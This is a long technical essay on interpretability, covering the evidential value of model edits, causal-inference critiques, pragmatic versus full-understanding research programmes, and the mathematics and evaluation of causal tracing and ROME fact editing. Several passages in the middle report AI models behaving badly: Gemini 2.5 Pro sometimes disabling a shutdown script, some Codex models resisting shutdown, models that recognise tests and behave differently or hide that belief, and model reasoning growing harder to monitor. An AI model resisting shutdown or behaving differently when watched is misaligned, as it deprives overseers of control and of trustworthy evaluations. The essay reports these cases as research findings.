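With the second set of numbers, a failed edit would be strong evidence against the account. An edit fails 5% of the time if the account is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong, so a failure would lower the probability that the account is right from 50% to about 5%. But this assumes that a correct account nearly always leads to a successful edit, which is often unrealistic. The network may have a backup for the component that the researcher changed. The change may also be too small to matter, or so large that later blocks receive activations unlike any in training.

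Suppose instead that the edit works 30% of the time if the account is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. If the account initially has a 50% probability of being right, a success raises that to 75%, while a failure lowers it only to 44%. So an editing method that often fails even when the account is right can still provide fairly good evidence when it succeeds, though its failures provide little.

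The work on knowledge neurons is roughly such a case. Dai and colleagues got the answer they wanted in only about a third of their edits, but the same operation on random neurons never produced it. By the sceptic's own reasoning, those edits are better evidence of where a fact is stored than an edit that works 95% of the time but would have worked nearly anywhere.

### What an intervention can establish

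The causal-inference literature contains a more exact version of the sceptical argument. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, on which evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. The lowest rung is for claims about association, such as that certain activations tend to occur when a model refuses a request. The next is for claims about intervention, such as that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The highest is for counterfactual claims, such as that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with.

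Suppose researchers alter the activations at one layer and the model refuses more often. According to Joshi and colleagues, the researchers can conclude that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the change will hold up against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal).

The same gap appears when researchers replace the activations of a set of components $S$ with activations from another run, and the behaviour changes. This shows that intervening on $S$ is sufficient to change the behaviour. Another set may be sufficient too, and the model may not need $S$ at all. To say that it needed $S$ on a particular prompt $x_0$ is to say that

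$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0),$$

where the left side is the output that the model would have given with $S$ switched off. Joshi and colleagues count this as a counterfactual claim, which requires a decision about what else to hold fixed. A network is easier to study than a patient in this respect, since a researcher can simply run the same prompt again without $S$. But if later attention heads compensate for the loss, the output may not change. Whether $S$ was necessary then depends on whether the researcher lets those heads respond or freezes them at their original values.

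Evidence of this kind rules out some accounts of a model but leaves a group that all fit the results so far, which the paper calls an equivalence class. It gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same, so only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Two accounts of a model may likewise predict the same result for every edit tried so far but different results for the next one. On this view, a successful edit supports an account but supports the others in the group just as much, so the most useful experiment is one for which they predict different results.

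The precision an account needs also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model towards a general behaviour may require identifying only the right group of dimensions, because related concepts can share it, while editing a fact requires identifying the individual dimensions. If so, a much vaguer account could be enough to make a model more polite than to change one fact and nothing else.

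Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how researchers describe their results. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had shown. In a typical case, a paper reported the effect of an intervention and said that a component "encodes" something. The study's results depend on the causal meanings its researchers assigned to common verbs, and some of the papers' authors may have meant less by them. Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

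The paper argues that edits fail on new wordings because researchers assume, without checking, that an effect they measured on one set of prompts will carry over to another. Causal inference has conditions for when effects carry over. The paper leaves for future research whether these conditions can predict, before anyone makes an edit, which prompts it will affect.

### Judging tools by what they achieve

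The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues that researchers should not set interpretability apart from other ways of studying and repairing models. He tells a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when a Google image classifier labelled many photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and supports a detailed mechanistic account with five types of evidence. When another researcher edits the model as the account suggests, it starts classifying gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people and suggests adding more. Retraining the model on the expanded data mostly solves the problem.

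Casper concludes that people should hold all methods to the same standard. In Casper's view, learning that a model gets 85% of its data right is an insight into the model, and so is the discovery that it loses only 2% of its performance without 90% of its weights, or a claim that certain neurons form a circuit. Casper judges each insight by whether it helps someone learn what they wanted to know or do what they wanted to do, and so doesn't consider it very important whether successful pruning counts as understanding.

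The parable is invented, so it shows what could happen, not how often it does. The real case also supports Casper's general point, but with a cruder solution. As of 2018, Google's fix was reportedly to stop the classifier from labelling anything as a gorilla, which required neither Alice's neurons nor Bob's data.

One reply is that mechanistic work deserves special treatment because it might reveal a deceptive model that behavioural tests could miss, one that would later act against its users. Casper answers that AI can do immense harm without deception, and that other methods could also help against deception.

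The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind adopted a similar position in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a distant goal, such as keeping future models from behaving differently when they think someone is testing them. Nobody can work on future models yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task, which is an objective task on today's models that tracks the goal. A proxy task is good if success at it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the goal.

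The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations from few features, and afterwards felt that it had learned little from these scores. It learned more from trying to use the autoencoders, often with poor results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the day after the post appeared, Nanda said that the autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools did better.

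The programme's other rule is to try the simplest methods first. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems at a computer terminal when it learned that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations, and it suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. The result may not hold for every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

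The main example from proponents of this view does use activations. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model could tell that it was in a test. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts describing a test and on prompts describing a real user, and subtracted this vector while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. They got this result without an account of how the model recognised tests.

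Even a tool that works may require some understanding before anyone can rely on its results. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the vector could also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it might have caused the 8% rather than revealed it. They think this is unlikely, but ruling it out requires learning more about what the vector does.

### Does the metric crowd out understanding?

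A 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that this programme judges research both by what it teaches about how a model works and by how much it improves a chosen metric, and that the second standard tends to replace the first. Methods that look inside a model take a lot of resources. If they also have to beat black-box baselines that take few, the research that continues will be whatever beat the baselines, which may not be what taught people the most. The post recommends committing either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

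The blog post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The blog post points out, as the method's inventors do, that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given statement and that the first model may describe things the activation doesn't contain. It concludes that the method fails as an explanation and may fail as a safety tool.

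The evidence so far favours only half of that conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents with access to the method did better than baselines on a benchmark that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers also used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they checked such findings by independent means. The method has therefore done well on the metric, but the complaint about understanding still stands because a good benchmark score does not show that any particular description is true.

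Nanda and colleagues partly anticipated the broader worry that the metric is crowding out understanding. They expect a new method to beat baselines, but for a finding about a model they ask only for correct, nontrivial predictions, which can be as simple as the effect of an intervention. If researchers keep using this test, they can measure understanding separately from a method's performance. The blog post gives only one worked example, so it remains unclear whether the crowding out is happening across the field.

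Another early objection was that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter who raised it asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, but they think interpretability already has more than enough of it because many researchers enjoy doing it.

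Joshi and colleagues make the more basic criticism that a good result on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out tools that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss any lie that the model had planned more carefully. They recommend continuing to look for ways in which performance on the proxy could differ from performance on the real goal.

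The sceptic's likelihood-ratio argument applies to tools as well as to accounts of a mechanism. If useless tools pass the proxy test nearly as often as useful ones, passing it is weak evidence that a tool is useful. People who judge tools only by results therefore still need a reason to expect those results to hold in new conditions. An account of the mechanism could provide one, but so could testing in many different conditions, which doesn't require such an account.

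### Has full understanding become less attractive?

The usefulness view rests partly on the claim that complete understanding seems far off, which some researchers dispute. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an OpenAI researcher's reply to the pragmatists, argues that the field is still finding simpler circuits that pass rigorous tests of faithfulness, and that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model.

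Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is even more optimistic. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that people must separate these concepts with a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, before studying them. This belief came partly from InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to its architecture and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who presents the essay as a working hypothesis, also believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this holds up, pragmatists will have less reason to treat reverse-engineering as out of reach. A sceptic would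 still want to know whether the descriptions of these neurons predict what happens when someone changes the neurons.

Researchers also disagree about how useful interpretability has been. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which it led to better models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for attributing a classifier's decisions to find a classifier that set a record on ImageNet. Later, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text, led to better versions of a rival to the transformer. These findings gave engineers new ideas, but the cases don't show that the same engineers would have failed without them, which a baseline would have to test.

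In December 2026 a second major group changed course. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text were improving. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

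Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had been impressed by how much it could learn from black-box methods such as reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey worries that these methods are getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The confusion in the shutdown example was easy to find because Gemini wrote it down. If a model did not write such reasoning down, the simple method would be less useful, and methods that read activations could then outperform it in comparisons where they do worse today. Comparisons between informed methods and black-box baselines may therefore need repeating as models change.

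### The questions of fact

Much of the disagreement depends on results that experiments can provide, though no experiment can settle how much understanding is worth for its own sake.

The sceptical argument depends on how often the same edit succeeds in parts of the model that the account doesn't identify. If it succeeds there nearly as often as in the part the account identifies, most published successes are weak evidence for the accounts that guided them. If it rarely succeeds there, the sceptics are wrong about those cases, even if the edits also have side effects or fail on some paraphrases.

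People who think success shows only that a method works mainly want to know whether methods based on an understanding of the model do better than fine-tuning and other black-box baselines. They compare how many side effects each method has, whether the change holds when prompts are reworded, and whether what was removed stays removed. Unlike people who treat success as evidence of understanding, they have no stake in which method wins.

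If an account identifies the parts that a model needs, pruning the other parts should do less harm than pruning the same number at random, even after both pruned models get the same recovery training. When a distilled student matches its teacher's outputs, researchers still have to find out whether it computes them in the same way.

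## Whether locating a fact tells us where to edit it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a language model stores facts. They looked for the activations that matter most when the model recalls a fact, then designed the editing method ROME to change the weights that produce those activations. The edits worked well, which the team took as evidence that they knew where and how the model stored facts. Later experiments showed that ROME works about as well in layers where, according to the same localization method, the fact is not stored.

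### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, the method they used to find these activations, measures how much one activation contributes to a correct answer. GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To trace this fact, a researcher runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual, and the researcher saves all its activations.
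2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that encode "The Space Needle" before they reach the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again, but at one token and one layer puts back the activation saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as normal.

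The tracing effect of an activation $h$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ that it brings back:

$$\text{Effect}(h) = P_{\text{noised},\,h\text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the corrupted-run probability by 8.7 points, nearly half of the drop the noise had caused.

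Effects were large in two places, the end of the prompt in the last layers and the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising because the model has to produce its answer there. At the second, the model has processed "The Space Needle" but not yet "is in downtown", so it seems to retrieve information about a subject before it reaches the words that specify which fact is needed.

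*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* separated the effects of MLPs and attention by restoring only what one kind of block had added to the residual stream. Restoring a single block did almost nothing, so the paper restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLPs raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, and restoring attention by only 1.6. When the residual stream was restored at an early layer but later MLPs were held at their corrupted values, most of the benefit disappeared. Holding attention at its corrupted values had no comparable effect.

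From this they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and add vectors that describe its properties, and that attention heads in higher layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well. The pattern has exceptions. For example, when the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the important token was "Windows", not "Player".

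### How ROME writes a new fact

ROME changes the second matrix of one MLP block, which this section calls $W$. It treats $W$ as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key is the list of neuron activations for a subject, and the value is the vector that the block adds to the stream. If the columns of $K$ are the existing keys and the columns of $V$ their values, ROME assumes that $W$ already fits them as closely as possible, in the sense of minimising $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

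$$WKK^\top = VK^\top.$$

The edit has to make the memory return a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$, and disturb the other pairs as little as possible. So the new matrix $\hat W$ should minimise $\|\hat WK - V\|^2$ subject to $\hat Wk_* = v_*$. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat WK - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat Wk_* - v_*),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

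$$\hat WKK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ removes $V$ altogether. Writing $C = KK^\top$, which is the (uncentred) covariance of the keys up to a constant factor,

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top.$$

The constraint $\hat Wk_* = v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

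The numerator is the value the researcher wants minus the value the block returns now. In the rank-one form $uv^\top$, $u$ is $\Lambda$ and $v$ is $C^{-1}k_*$.

Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the model's activations on Wikipedia text. They compute $k_*$ by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. They use gradient descent to find a vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer when substituted for the block's output at that token. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", which protects the model's other information about the subject.

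ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its extension, MEMIT, inserts thousands at once by solving a similar least-squares problem for the whole batch and spreading the change over several layers.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a block has two neurons and adds two numbers to the stream, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

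The entries of $C$ mean that the first neuron is generally more active than the second across ordinary text. For the key $k_*$ the block now returns $Wk_* = (2, 1)$, so it falls short of the target by $(0, 5)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$, and $\Lambda = (0, 5)/1.25 = (0, 4)$. The edited matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

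and $\hat Wk_* = (2, 6)$, as required.

The edit also changes the value for another subject, whose key is $(1, 0)$, from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, a disturbance of 1. If the edit had ignored $C$ and used $k_*$ instead of $C^{-1}k_*$, the disturbance would have been 2.5. Dividing by $C$ moves the edit away from the neuron that other inputs use most, but increases the disturbance to inputs that use the second neuron.

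Now suppose that the block had been blank, with every entry of $W$ equal to zero. It falls short by the whole of $(2, 6)$, so $\Lambda = (1.6, 4.8)$ and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.6 \\ 1.2 & 4.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat Wk_* = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit succeeds just as exactly in a block that stored nothing. The same is true for any $W$, because

$$\hat Wk_* = Wk_* + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*.$$

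The old contents of the block cancel out, and the formula requires only that $C$ has an inverse and $k_*$ is not zero. Meeting the constraint therefore can't show that the block held the old fact.

Describing $W$ as a memory doesn't help either, because any matrix can be described that way. For any $W$, we can define the values as $V = WK$, and $W$ then fits them perfectly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that ROME starts from this observation, which holds for any linear transformation, and applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

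### What a successful edit does test

ROME needs more than this algebra to work in a real model. For the new answer to appear when the question is reworded, the subject's neuron activations have to stay close to $k_*$ in different contexts. For facts about other subjects to stay unchanged, those subjects' activations must not line up with $C^{-1}k_*$. The later layers also have to turn $v_*$ into the new answer.

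Meng and colleagues built the dataset CounterFact to test such edits. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, such as that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. A typical record also has two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is correct and should stay. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one for essentially all the edited prompts and for 96.4% of the paraphrases. On the neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was still more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit.

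These are good results, and they support part of the proposed mechanism. They suggest that the edited block receives a distinctive representation of the subject and that later layers can use what the block adds. But both are properties of the network around $W$, and both could hold even if the block had played no part in recalling the old fact.

Meng and colleagues also argued for storage by testing ROME at every layer and at several token positions. It generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, close to where the tracing effects had peaked. But the comparison averaged over many facts, so it could not show whether a fact that traces to layer 30 is better edited at layer 30.

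### Do traces predict where edits work?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues made the comparison one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, and 652 CounterFact facts that it could complete correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They also edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers and calculated a rewrite score:

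$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

An edit that raises the new answer's probability from 2% to 99% scores $0.97/0.98$, or about 0.99.

ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but a substantial share of the facts had their largest tracing effects elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If editing depended on finding the fact, ROME at layer 6 should have worked best for facts with large tracing effects at layer 6. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success at that layer was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero.

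Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each piece of information explained:

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Anyone who already knows which layer the edit is in learns almost nothing more from the trace.

An obvious objection to this result is that there was hardly any variation in rewrite scores for the traces to explain. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The last layer probably also accounts for much of the large figure for layer choice. ROME's edit takes effect at the subject's last token, and after the last layer there are no attention heads left to carry the change to the end of the prompt, so the score there would be low wherever the model stored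 the fact.

But the results for paraphrases answer most of this objection. Layer choice explained only 27.9% of the variation in paraphrase scores, so the traces could have explained much more. Adding them raised the figure to just 30.3%. The traces did no better when Hase and colleagues kept only the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The researchers also got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

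The high scores across layers weaken ROME's success as evidence of where a fact is stored. If we treat the average scores as success rates, edits at layer 6 succeed about 99% of the time, and edits at most of the other layers succeed at least 96% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.03 at most, so a successful edit at layer 6 is almost no evidence that layer 6 held the fact.

### Editing problems that resemble tracing

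Inserting a false answer is a different task from restoring a true one, so the traces might predict success at some other kind of edit. Hase and colleagues tried four alternatives, each with four editing methods (ROME, MEMIT, one-layer fine-tuning and five-layer fine-tuning). The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest increase in R², across the four methods, from adding tracing effects to a regression that already included the edited layer.

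| Problem | What the edit should do | Largest gain in R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the subject was noised | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when the subject is noised | 0.032 |

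Perhaps the most surprising result is that the traces were almost useless for Fact Erasure. Knowing where a fact is would seem to help most when the goal is to remove it.

Fact Forcing partly restores the link because, like causal tracing, it gives the model a noised subject and tries to recover the true answer. Causal tracing does this by restoring clean activations, and Fact Forcing does it by changing weights. A layer where restoring the activations helps is therefore also a likely place for a weight change that compensates for the noise. Hase and colleagues attributed the improvement to the noised input by elimination, because the other editing problems had varied the target answer and the direction of the change without producing a similar link.

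Even so, tracing effects added only about 3 percentage points for the two kinds of fine-tuning, and less than 1 for ROME and MEMIT. An engineer would still have done better to ignore the traces and always edit an early-to-middle layer. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, since there is little reason to make a model answer questions about a subject it can't identify.

### Storing a fact and overriding it

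One defense of causal tracing is that it tests the effect of restoring activations, not weights. The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that the first 15 layers have added, so a large effect there shows that the information is present by layer 15, but an earlier layer may have supplied it. Restoring only the MLP outputs narrows this down, though a window of five or ten layers still can't isolate a single layer. The window can also shift the layer where the effect peaks. With a window of ten, the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the result for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, so the peaks for many facts tend to fall at layer 5.

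Hase and colleagues accept much of this defence. They think that tracing gives real information about where activations carry a fact, and that where best to edit is a separate question. They also credit tracing with pointing to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But they object to using editing success to check the localization, because if the two questions are separate, a successful edit doesn't support the tracing result.

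Another reply is that an edit can change a fact without touching the layers that store it. If layers 16 to 20 supply "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 or layer 22 can add enough of "Paris" to outweigh them, though the edit at layer 22 works only if attention has not yet copied the information onward. The old fact may still be in the weights, but the model no longer gives it as the answer. Hase and colleagues propose this kind of overriding as a hypothesis, which they summarise as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

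This is very close to the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP could store any fact, which would explain why ROME works in so many layers. Meng and colleagues disagree with Hase and colleagues about how surprising it would be if the conjecture were right, though both groups cite the same 2021 study of the language model BERT. Meng and colleagues cite it as showing that layers can be swapped with little effect, and Hase and colleagues as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

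Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how an edit can succeed in a block that has nothing to do with the fact. The second matrix of an MLP has many more inputs than outputs. In a small GPT-2 model it turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations don't affect the block's output. The activations can still differ along these dimensions from one subject to another. The block can also produce outputs that could change the model's answer, but it doesn't normally produce them in response to the subject.

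A rank-one edit can connect the two. It detects the subject partly through dimensions that the original matrix ignored, and responds with an output that the block could always have produced. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway. In symbols, they replaced each ROME edit with a change to the activations along a single direction

$$v = \alpha W^{+}a + u, \qquad Wu = 0,$$

where $a$ is the vector that the ROME edit adds, $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $u$ lies entirely in the ignored dimensions. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this change closely matched the ROME edit in its effects. When they removed $u$, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The intervention thus depended on information that the unedited block had been throwing away.

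Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in a separate task, working out which of two people receives an object, even after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They conclude that most MLPs between two components that pass information to each other will contain one. They consider a ROME edit genuine even if it uses a dormant pathway, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but they think its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact. The close match with ROME covers only layers 20 to 35, so it doesn't show that edits at layers 15 to 18, where tracing and editing had peaked, work in the same way.

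### Newer models and other kinds of model

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), which introduces an editing method, traces each model and edits the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. In the language model Qwen3, the peak effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. This training may have moved the facts, or it may have changed only how the model processes the prompt.

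The traced layer can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. These are only a few examples, but they count against the idea that one layer stores the fact, because rephrasing the prompt shouldn't change where a fact is stored.

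Other recent results look more favourable to tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effects had faded. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits were better and more specific at the layers and words with larger tracing effects.

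These results don't necessarily contradict those of Hase and colleagues. The LLaDA correlation is across layers, the same comparison Meng and colleagues made, while Hase and colleagues asked whether a fact's own trace helps predict edit success once the layer is known. Edits may on average work best in the layers where tracing effects are on average largest, even though a particular fact's trace doesn't show where to edit it.

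Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, provide the most direct test of tracing as an average guide. They edited three models with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, at layers chosen in different ways. The overall scores below come from the question-answering dataset zsRE and combine success on the edited question, paraphrases, unrelated facts and questions that require a step of reasoning:

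| Model | Random layers (mean of three) | Layer chosen by tracing | Layer chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

Layers chosen by tracing did better than layers chosen at random in all three models, so tracing carries some useful information. But with only three random layers per model, one very late layer could lower the random score a lot.

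The gradient method did better still, and in the sense used here it is a black-box baseline. For each layer it computes

$$\phi_L = \sum_i g_{L,i}^\top\, g'_{L,i},$$

where $g_{L,i}$ is the gradient of the loss on the old answer to question $i$ with respect to that layer's weights, and $g'_{L,i}$ is the gradient for the new answer. It picks the layer with the highest total, after discarding layers with extreme scores. Datta and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, a higher score for a question guarantees that a smaller weight change is enough to install its new answer. That is a reason to expect a layer to be easy to override, whether or not it stores the fact. The advantage over tracing was modest, averaging about 2% on GPT-2 XL, and tracing won in a few of their comparisons.

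They also found that editing one fixed layer per model usually works almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. With GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, the best fixed layer reached 98.7% accuracy on the edited prompts, compared with 100% when the layer was chosen per fact. The gap was larger on a dataset of biographies, 82.6% against 89.0%, but the layer chosen by tracing reached only 68.9% there. A layer that worked well on one dataset also tended to work well on others, so an engineer can find a good one by trying every layer on a small sample. For long texts, tracing could take about as long as this exhaustive search.

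The best layer to edit also depends on what the engineer wants. For GPT-2 XL on zsRE, counting layers from 0 to 47, edits at layer 19 produced the new answer most reliably, edits at layer 17 worked best for paraphrases, and edits at layer 29 worked best for questions that required reasoning from the new fact. Edits at layer 47 disturbed unrelated facts least, probably because an edit in the last layer changes very little. The facts can't have been stored in a different place for each test, so at least some of these layers must be good places to edit for reasons other than storage.

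In models that process images as well as text, the choice of layer may matter even less. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that edits to Gemma3 succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers and 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing. Tracing had a clearer advantage on a harder test of generalisation, 75.0% against 70.9%, but did slightly worse on a harder test of side effects. The paper's editing method uses a separate trained network to compute the weight changes, which may be why it can succeed in the last layers when ROME can't.

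Some newer models may not keep their facts in MLPs. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced facts in 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar pattern of large effects in early MLPs, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the largest effects were in the attention blocks of the earliest layers.

Choe and colleagues' two main tests gave conflicting results. Restoring early attention in the Qwen models brought back much of the right answer, but holding it at its corrupted values while restoring the rest of the stream did little harm. They concluded that the second test had failed to suppress attention properly, and switched to zeroing the blocks' outputs, which again pointed to attention. They may be right, but the localization then depends on which test they trust. They also didn't edit any of the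 models, so we don't yet know whether editing early attention in Qwen would work better than editing its MLPs.

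## Whether edits at random places work as well

ROME edits succeed in most layers of a network, but a whole layer is large, so editing only a few attention heads could be a stricter test. Wang and Veitch tried this with truthfulness, using a small set of heads that an earlier method had picked out. Edits to those heads worked much better than edits in an ordinary random control, but the advantage largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each location.

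### Inference-time intervention

The earlier method comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. Their method has five steps:

1. Give the model a question followed by a true or a false answer, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
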